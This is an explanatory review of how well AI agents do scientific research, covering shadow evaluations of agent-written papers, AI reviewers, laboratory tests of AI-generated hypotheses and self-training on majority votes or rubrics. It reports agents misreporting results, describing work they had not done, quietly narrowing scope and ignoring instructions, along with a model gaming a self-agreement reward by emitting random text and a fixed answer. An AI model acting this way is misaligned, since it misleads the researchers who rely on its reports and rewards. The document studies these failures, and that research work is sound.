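One problem was poor judgement about what counts as publishable research. The Personas agent picked five traits itself (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason, and its results didn't extend to a larger set of ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of it, but a model trained on cheerful text may use more cheerful words only because it has picked up the vocabulary.

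The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. When a reviewer challenged the basis of a result, they added caveats or made a smaller claim. A good researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or asked the question differently. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, noticed that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, what remained was "narrower and less interesting".

Both agents rarely abandoned a failing project and started again. They could have given a fresh subagent the original question without mentioning the failed attempts, but they hardly ever did, even though they constantly used subagents for other jobs. The evaluation's design may have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed.

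The agents also struggled to manage time and money. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours because early results looked good. Both agents could check their model budgets at any time, but left more than half unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

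Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a $60 credit for refine.ink, the strongest AI reviewing tool available to them, but one never used the credit. An agent on a long project has to keep summarising its earlier work to fit within the model's text limit, and instructions can get lost in the process.

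Some of the researchers disagree about these failures, for example about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early belief. It is hard to tell from the logs, since either would produce a paper that grows more cautious without getting better.

### What the agents did well

The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, rented and repaired machines, reviewed the literature and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to handle things such as passwords and a bug in OpenClaw. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

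The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the early hypotheses reasonable and a few of the results interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Africa thought this was significant because it went against what researchers would now expect.

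The agents were also fairly honest, unlike those in InnovationEval, which exaggerated their results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The agents dropped their exciting initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible overall score, called the paper's honesty "commendable".

### Can an AI reviewer tell good papers from bad?

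Each agent could ask a subagent to review its paper. This reviewer saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' other outside reviewers were much more critical, and one objected that the results depended on a single example. Both agents still gave the favourable review too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

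The agents' own reviewer correctly rejected both papers, but because both were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right every time. Testing whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones would require giving it some good ones. The two original human papers would be an obvious place to start, though two more papers wouldn't settle the question. If an AI reviewer proved reliable, developers could use its verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning to train agents to do better research.

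Reviewers' comments are more informative than their verdicts. Africa criticised the Personas agent for apparently hand-picking its traits, and the agent's own reviewer made the same complaint, which a program that always rejects couldn't do. However, the AI reviews listed serious flaws next to trivial ones, so the agent treated both as about equally important. The AI reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright.

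Lu and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on both accepted and rejected ICLR submissions, comparing its decisions with the conference's. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Rejecting every paper scores 50% (the average of 0% and 100%), the same as guessing. On papers from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in training, the automated reviewer scored 66%. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021, using one committee's decisions to predict the other's also scored 66%.

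Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. But it makes the opposite mistakes:

| | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer (2025 papers) | 52% | 17% |

Here "wrongly" only means contrary to the conference's decision, which is itself partly luck. The automated reviewer's higher rate of wrong acceptances matters most when good papers are rare, as they probably are among papers by AI systems. Suppose 10 papers out of 100 deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of them and 47 bad ones, while the human committee would accept about 5 of them and 15 bad ones. So a developer who used the automated reviewer to select good papers would get mostly bad ones.

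*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes ResearchArena, in which agents take a project from the first idea through planning and experiments to a finished paper. It compares the Stanford Agentic Reviewer with peer review that also covers the agents' other outputs, and with human inspection. It concludes that the Stanford tool can't be trusted on its own. This agrees with the shadow evaluations, where the same tool gave favorable reviews to drafts that turned out to be poor.

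*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. Most of their experiments used small language models, so other agents could repeat them. But running the code can't show whether a result is worth having, and the agents produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise describes the research as rigorous but in need of human guidance.

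Different AI reviewers also have different standards. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed the same five agent-written papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average score of 5.4 out of 10 and rated all five good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave an average of 4.1 and recommended rejection in two of its ten reviews. On one paper, Gemini recommended minor revisions while Muse recommended major revisions or rejection. A developer could make the same system look better by choosing Gemini as the reviewer. But both models rated the papers high on correctness and low on novelty and clarity, so their ratings of particular qualities may be more useful than their overall scores.

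AI reviewers can also give too much weight to long appendices. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found this bias in four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, when they reviewed 800 conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. Appendices usually have no page limit, so an agent that learned to please such a reviewer might write longer ones.

### Two papers and two rejections

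The most obvious objection to the shadow evaluations is that there were only two. Agents that could satisfy the original authors on half of all such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. Two rejections are strong evidence only against a success rate of about 78% or more, at which agents would fail on both less than one time in twenty.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that they saw the same failures in all five runs, including two early trials and a repeat with another model. The logs make it much more believable that the failures have common causes. But all five runs used the same two questions, both about AI and both needing a new idea. Agents might do better on more routine extensions of existing work.

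More shadow evaluations would take a lot of expert time, because grading a whole paper properly can take days. Experts can judge many more pieces of work if each one is shorter. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They had invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, so only a small minority took part. The ratings also don't measure whether the AI system could have tested the hypotheses.

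### Graders with a stake in the answer

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but said he wouldn't put this in a review. The graders are also coauthors of the shadow evaluation study, and one member of the study's core team helped write the original TabPFN paper.

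*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that its core team doubts AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly into superintelligence, and that this view may have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They invited colleagues with other views and asked twelve of them for predictions in advance. The median prediction was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would get at least a weak accept. In future evaluations, they would like the core team to include people who disagree with them.

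These papers broke the page limit, contradicted themselves and drew conclusions that their experiments couldn't support. Bias could plausibly lead reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but these problems didn't depend on taste. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews, along with the paper and logs from the Personas run, so other experts can form their own opinions. They held back the TabPFN paper and logs because the original study was still unpublished.

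### The model or the scaffold?

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Nature news report, mentions an expert who thinks tighter constraints on the agent would have fixed some of the failures. This is plausible for the missed page limits and unspent budgets, which a simple program could monitor, but it is less clear how a program would make an agent think of a better experiment.

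A bug in OpenClaw also crashed the session and made the agent lose part of its memory of the project. This happened 14 times to the TabPFN agent and five times to the Personas agent. Kirgis and colleagues doubt the crashes mattered much, because the two papers failed in similar ways despite the difference. After the early trials, they had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which was one of the mistakes it was supposed to prevent.

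Their main reply was to repeat the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models. If the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a new review of its draft. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new. It did find and use a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between places, rather than relying almost entirely on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars of that for writing the paper.

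This makes it unlikely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 alone was to blame. The team spent less effort adapting Codex, so a carefully designed scaffold could still do much better. The researchers appear to have assessed this draft themselves, without a score from the original authors.

Six days is also much less than the months that people spent on the original papers. But the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, and the OpenClaw agents stopped with money left over. The graders mostly complained about how the agents chose and interpreted experiments, and more time might have produced a longer paper with the same faults. Letting the model reason more did help, as the early trials without extended reasoning produced even worse papers.

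### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to a follow-up is a larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. This produced 15 problems with no published answer. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, which the agents could read before they started.

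Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all of the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

A judge model, not the scientists, graded these papers against the scientists' conditions. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models being tested, so its lead over the others may be partly favouritism. The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item. Still, Lee and colleagues found familiar problems in the logs. Agents judged their own work leniently, seldom went back to try another approach, and reduced the scope of the project without saying so.

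The results on honesty are harder to reconcile. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no serious misreporting in the two it wrote for them. They had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work, which may have helped. The integrity check also covers mismatches between a paper and its code, and Nguyen found at least one such inconsistency in the TabPFN paper, in its two descriptions of the same test.

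Results from political science are more encouraging. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Designing a study on paper is easier than deciding what to do when its first experiments fail, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong. Those agents also didn't have to find a good question, because they were given the one from the original research.

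## Hypotheses in biology and medicine, tested in the laboratory

Experts can judge whether a hypothesis is plausible and new, but finding out whether it is true usually takes an experiment. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, writes hypotheses in biology and medicine for laboratories to test. A laboratory can test only a few, so the system has to rank them before anyone knows which are right.

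### How the co-scientist works

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a particular cancer, and can add constraints or background papers. Several agents then work on the goal. They all run Google's Gemini model, with different instructions:

1. The generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a discussion between experts.
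2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. In its most thorough kind of review, it breaks the hypothesis down into assumptions and checks them separately.
3. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their ratings.
4. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the best ones. The originals stay in the competition, so a bad revision can't push out a good idea.
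5. The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The co-scientist improves its hypotheses only by revising them and ranking them again, without changing Gemini's parameters. Other developers train models to write better research plans by rewarding plans that meet written criteria.

### Rating hypotheses like chess players

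The ratings use the Elo system from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula for A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E_A), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K limits how much a single comparison can change the rating.

Suppose K is 32, and a new hypothesis rated 1200 is compared with one rated 1400. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the other hypothesis loses the same number, so the ratings become 1224 and 1376. If it loses, its rating falls by about 8 points.

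Ranking 100 hypotheses by comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. The co-scientist saves effort by concentrating on hypotheses that are new, highly rated or similar to each other. For the highest-rated ones, it simulates a debate over several turns, in which Gemini argues both sides and then picks the winner. In the kind of debate that researchers have proposed for supervising AI, a weaker judge decides instead.

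The co-scientist's ratings summarise Gemini's judgments of the hypotheses, whereas chess ratings summarise the results of actual games. One hypothesis would rank first even if all 100 were false. More comparisons would measure Gemini's judgments more precisely but would add no new information about biology.

Google tested Gemini's ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. So the ratings are some evidence of correctness, at least on questions that people have already answered. Google needed laboratory experiments to test answers to open questions.

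### Leukaemia drugs

Google's researchers asked the co-scientist for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. They wanted drugs that doctors already use for other diseases, since these have known side effects and could reach patients sooner. Cancer specialists reviewed the highest-ranked proposals and picked five for the first tests. Three slowed or killed leukaemia cells in a dish, at concentrations that a patient's blood could plausibly reach.

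The specialists' choices make it hard to say how much the ranking contributed. They might have picked three good drugs out of five from any sensible list. Many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, including cells from cancers they don't help treat, so testing five randomly chosen cancer drugs would have been a useful comparison.

One of the successes, binimetinib, is a melanoma drug that doctors had already tried in leukaemia patients, with little benefit in a small trial published in 2019. The cell test correctly showed that binimetinib acts on leukaemia cells, but this was not enough to make it a good treatment.

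Google also tested some suggestions that had no earlier laboratory evidence in this disease. One, an experimental compound called KIRA6, inhibited one of the leukaemia cell lines at a very low concentration. This is better evidence that the system can find something new, though KIRA6 isn't an approved drug and would need safety testing from the beginning.

The tests also covered combinations of drugs that might work better together, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). The paper argues that such results justify the narrow claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates with some support from cell tests. It warns against mistaking a hypothesis that is ready to test for a scientific discovery.

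### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked the co-scientist which epigenetic regulators (proteins that help control which genes are active) might be good targets for treating it. It proposed three, and Peltz's laboratory tested drugs against all of them on organoids, tiny pieces of tissue grown in the lab, here from human liver cells.

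Drugs against two of the three targets reduced the scarring. One was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a type of lymphoma. It also seemed to help liver cells regenerate. Peltz had picked two other targets from the literature, and drugs against those didn't work.

Direct comparisons of an AI system's ideas with an expert's under the same conditions are rare and valuable, but this one covered only five targets. If two of the five were going to work and the targets had been split at random between the AI system and Peltz, the AI system would have had both of the good ones 30% of the time.

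Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics questioned how new the idea was, telling New Scientist that the drugs were all well known to reduce fibrosis. If so, the co-scientist had found a good lead in the literature that Peltz had passed over. That would still help a laboratory decide what to test next, but it would be weaker evidence of discovery.

### A secret about bacteria

The bacterial case tested the AI on a question whose answer was withheld from it. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London lead a group that studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria with the help of phages (viruses that infect bacteria). A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria, so most phages can infect only a narrow range of hosts. The question was how nearly identical cf-PICIs nevertheless get into quite different species.

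The group already knew the answer from experiments it had not yet published. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but takes its tail from a phage, and it can use tails from phages that infect different species. The tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The researchers gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem with some background. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, with the group's answer ranked first.

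Much of this answer was already in print. The group had shown in a 2023 paper that cf-PICIs make their own shells and take tails from phages. The missing step was that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

The group spent part of its ten years producing the papers that the co-scientist relied on, and part doing the experiments that showed the answer was correct. The co-scientist did neither, so the contrast that news reports often drew between its two days and the group's ten years is misleading. The researchers also knew the answer when they wrote the question, so they could tell which background facts were relevant. Researchers who were still looking for the answer might have described the problem less helpfully.

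Still, the system ranked the right explanation first among many possible ones, but a single success doesn't show how often it would do so.

### Robin and a treatment for blindness

The co-scientist hands over its hypotheses and leaves the analysis of the experiments to people. Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results and uses them to propose the next round. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how they used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It went like this:

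1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. A judge model compared the proposals in pairs to rank them. The winner was to help the cells behind the retina swallow and clear away debris.
2. Robin read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs or compounds and ranked them in the same way.
3. People tested the top five. One, a compound called Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. It works by blocking an enzyme called ROCK.
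4. Robin suggested measuring how Y-27632 changes the activity of the cells' genes. The activity of one gene, which helps cells pump out fats, tripled.
5. Robin proposed more drugs, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

Ghareeb and colleagues call Robin's approach "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate than the claim in their abstract that Robin is the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new candidate treatment. People did all the laboratory work and made some of the scientific decisions. For example, Robin suggested feeding the cells fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they were available. Experts in the field also had to write careful instructions for Robin's data analysis agent before its results were reliable.

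The idea built on earlier work. Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 helped weak retinal cells swallow more, and other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease. Robin's contribution was to connect these findings to the dry form. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse's team acknowledges that this was not yet a "move 37", the move in a 2016 Go match that startled professional players and helped the program AlphaGo win. The team also thinks the idea would have been very hard to come up with without AI agents, which may be right but can't be checked now.

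### One experiment, two answers

According to Robin's analysis, cells treated with ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells. When people analysed the results, they found that the treated cells swallowed 1.75 times as much.

The experiment used a machine that measures how brightly each cell glows after swallowing beads. Someone then has to decide which signals come from single, living cells and which come from clumps, dead cells or debris. Ghareeb and colleagues note that scientists make these choices differently, which can change the conclusions. They also found that Robin's answers varied from run to run, so Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus. This removes random differences between runs, but if the model makes the same questionable choice every time, the consensus will include it.

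Both analyses show that the drug has an effect, which may be enough for deciding whether to keep studying ripasudil. But the size of the effect matters a great deal for a treatment. The preprint's main text gives the larger number first and the smaller one in brackets.

Nature published the Robin and co-scientist papers on the same day, 19 May 2026. By then FutureHouse's researchers had also confirmed their result in primary human retinal cells, which are taken directly from human tissue, according to *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), a short announcement of the Nature paper. These cells are closer to a patient's eye than a cell line that has been growing in laboratories for years. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful compound, KL001. Nature Asia reports that the treatments would still need further preclinical tests and then clinical trials.

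### Kosmos, judged one statement at a time

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. Kosmos receives a dataset and a research goal, then works for up to 12 hours. In a typical run, its agents read about 1,500 papers, write about 42,000 lines of code, and share their findings through a common record. It then writes a report in which every statement cites code or a paper.

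This let Edison's researchers break up the reports and have experts check them piece by piece. The experts judged 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% of them accurate:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

About two in five of the interpretations were wrong, but with only 19 of them, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The pattern still makes sense, because an expert or an agent can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but it is harder to check a judgment about what several findings mean together. That judgment is also what a scientist most wants from such a report.

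Edison also presented seven discoveries from Kosmos, in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Three matched findings that people had already made but Kosmos had not seen, and Edison described the other four as new. Most of the evidence came from computer analysis of data that scientists had already collected, rather than from new experiments. Edison warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and recommended running it several times on the same goal.

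*An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, Nature Medicine, November 2026) describes OpenScientist, an open-source system for similar work that experts evaluated on five case studies. In one, OpenScientist used proteins in blood plasma to build a model that predicts how long people will survive, and the model also worked on a group of people whose data the researchers had hidden from it. Testing on hidden data is much cheaper than running a new experiment and protects well against patterns that exist only by chance, but it can't show that changing one of those proteins would help anybody live longer.

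### What an experiment can settle

Laboratory tests are a much stronger check than a rating by Gemini. In a well-run experiment, how cells respond to a drug doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument for it is, or on how any model or reviewer rated it.

Laboratory tests are also slow. A team of agents in Anthropic's August study tried about 150 training methods in at most two days, while Robin's two rounds covered 15 candidate treatments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing. In biology, each test is expensive and gives only partial information, so AI systems would have to learn from feedback that is rare, late and noisy. The paper describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal", although laboratory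 tests have confirmed findings from several systems.

A negative result may also be inconclusive. In Robin's experiments, the cells spent an hour with each drug and then three hours with the beads. A drug that failed might have worked at another dose or over a longer time. Ghareeb and colleagues make the same point about comparing ripasudil with Y-27632.

A positive laboratory result is evidence only for the effect that was tested. Ripasudil made cells in a dish swallow more beads over a few hours, whereas macular degeneration develops over years in an eye with a blood supply, an immune system and many kinds of cell. Nobody yet knows whether swallowing more debris would slow the disease, or whether enough of the drug would reach the right cells. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved, and nearly all of those had looked promising in the laboratory.

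Chance is also a problem when researchers test many candidates and report the best. If a laboratory tests 15 useless drugs, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear to work. This probably doesn't explain Robin's result, because two drugs that block the same enzyme both worked and earlier research pointed the same way. Chance is more of a concern for isolated successes.

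Readers of these papers usually can't tell how many diseases or research goals the developers tried before choosing which to write about. Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with the same problem in mathematics by fixing their list of Erdős problems in advance. A laboratory could similarly publish an AI system's ranked list of drugs before testing anything, then test some from the top and some from the bottom without telling the experimenters which were which. If the drugs from the top did no better, the ranking would not have helped in choosing drugs, even if several of the top ones worked.

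## Training on a model's own agreement or on written grading criteria

Laboratory experiments are too slow and expensive to supply the many thousands of rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that language models can produce themselves. One method has a model attempt the same problem repeatedly and rewards the answer that most attempts agree on. Another gives a judge model a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and has it decide how many of them an attempt meets.

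### Using the majority answer as the answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without giving it the answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each one and treats the most common result as correct.
3. The program keeps 32 of the answers. Those that match the most common result get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
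4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, just as it would with a real answer key.
5. The updated model answers the questions again, so the most common result can change as training goes on.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics:

| Test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
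| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mixed difficulty) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, this worked almost as well as training on the real answers. A single attempt by the trained model was also more accurate than a majority vote by the original model on every test where Zuo and colleagues compared them, so the model did more than learn to repeat its original votes. Training on one test improved scores on the others too. But on GPQA, the five other models in the main experiment gained only 1 to 5 points.

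### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question five times, and each attempt has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three attempts are, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

So the vote is right more often than a single attempt, and training on it should help. But if each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. In the other cases, training rewards the error and makes it more likely.

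Voting works well against occasional slips, but badly when a misconception leads many attempts to the same wrong answer. If the wrong attempts all gave different answers, two right ones would be enough to win the vote, and the model with a 40% chance would get the right label about 66% of the time. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the correct answer often isn't the most common one, sometimes because the model has a systematic bias.

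At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's errors were so scattered that even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and see it as a main reason why the method works on hard questions. But the model was right only about 13% of the time, so a program that gave every answer 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Training encourages the answers that receive a 1, and whenever the majority is wrong, all of those answers are wrong.

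The gains probably don't depend much on the labels being right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its scores on other problems still went up (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). They also cite an earlier explanation, that the first gains come from learning to present answers in the right format. Some of Zuo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 26% to 71% correct, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have known how to solve a problem but run out of tokens before finishing.

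### Confident agreement on nothing

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed nearly the same method at about the same time and ran it for longer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On a third set, with about 17,000 mostly harder problems, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum.

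The researchers read the outputs and found that the model was writing random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The same collapse happened on one of the easier sets when training continued past two full passes through it.

He and colleagues worked out why the process tends towards certainty. In their analysis, one round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), by at most a constant factor, where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. If the factor is 2 and *p* starts at 40%, then *p* can rise to 57% after one round, 73% after two and 84% after three. As long as the same answer wins every vote, *p* approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is right. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one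 at a time, it became surer of its initial answer on 22 of them, right or wrong, and changed its answer on only three.

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model's confidence directly, for example by using the probability it gave to its own answer. In experiments by He and colleagues on a small model, five rewards of both kinds all helped at first and then did harm. Rewarding total probability taught the model to write answers that were too short, because the probabilities of an answer's tokens multiply and longer answers therefore have a lower total. At 90% per token, three tokens have a probability of 73% and thirty tokens have 4%. Rewarding average confidence per token made answers too long, since a model can be very confident about repeating itself. Majority voting was among the slowest to deteriorate, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

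The amount of data also mattered. Over 600 steps, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. With few problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each and then has little left to learn. This may be why test-time training, which uses small test sets, looked so successful. The method is therefore useful for improving a model's performance on a particular set of questions, but not for training on ever larger collections of unanswered ones.

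Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Developers can use scores on a few questions with known answers to decide when to stop training early, take majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained, or train only on the easiest third of the problems. All three give up part of the original goal of learning from problems nobody can answer. Later methods apply stricter checks to labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to overturn wrong majority answers. As of November 2026, there was still no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

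He and his colleagues think checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as running code or using a proof checker, are more promising. They also had a model check its own attempts at a number puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and the model kept improving without collapsing.

A more basic problem with voting in open-ended research is that a program can only count answers that match. Among 64 attempts at a competition problem, 20 may give the answer 18, but 64 research plans will all be different.

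### Grading criteria taken from finished papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Carrying out every plan to grade it would have been far too slow, so they took grading criteria from research people had already finished.

For each paper, one language model picked out up to three interesting insights. For each insight, it wrote a description of the problem the researchers had faced that didn't reveal their solution, 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, and a reference solution. A second model reduced the criteria to ten and chose the best of the three sets. This produced 6,872 training problems from machine learning papers, and collections from medicine and from recent papers in eight other subjects.

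One problem was to design a system that automatically improves software tools' documentation so that language models can use the tools better. Some of its ten criteria repeat requirements in the problem, such as full automation. Others were hidden from the model that wrote the plans. One of these requires trial and error, and another requires a rule that stops the revisions by comparing successive versions.

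The grader was a copy of the model, Qwen3-30B, from before training. It was no more capable than the model it graded, but it was given the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any violations of seven general guidelines, for example that a plan should be specific, justified and not needlessly expensive. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or had the wrong format. A plan that met eight of the ten criteria would earn 0.8, or −0.2 if it was too long. Without the limit, plans became much longer, since a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion.

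Training on the criteria worked much better than training a model to imitate the reference solutions. In an early experiment with a smaller model, imitation reduced the share of criteria met from 12% to 3%. The model copied the style of the solutions, including their first word, and began to ignore the problem's requirements.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine learning experts compare the plans the model wrote for 100 problems before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, and the work took 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They also considered 84% of the grading criteria necessary for a good plan.

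This is good evidence that the plans improved in ways experts can judge by reading them. The experts thought the trained model's plans met the requirements better and tested the hypotheses more thoroughly. But they found the original model's plans more feasible in 64% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 56%. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so we don't know whether the extra thoroughness would have been worth the extra work.

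The criteria also favour the solution in the original paper. A plan that used a good method other than trial and error to find out what is wrong with a tool's documentation would lose a mark. In First Proof, referees could recognise a correct answer that differed from the contributors' own. A grader with a fixed list can do this only if the list describes what a solution must achieve, not how to achieve it.

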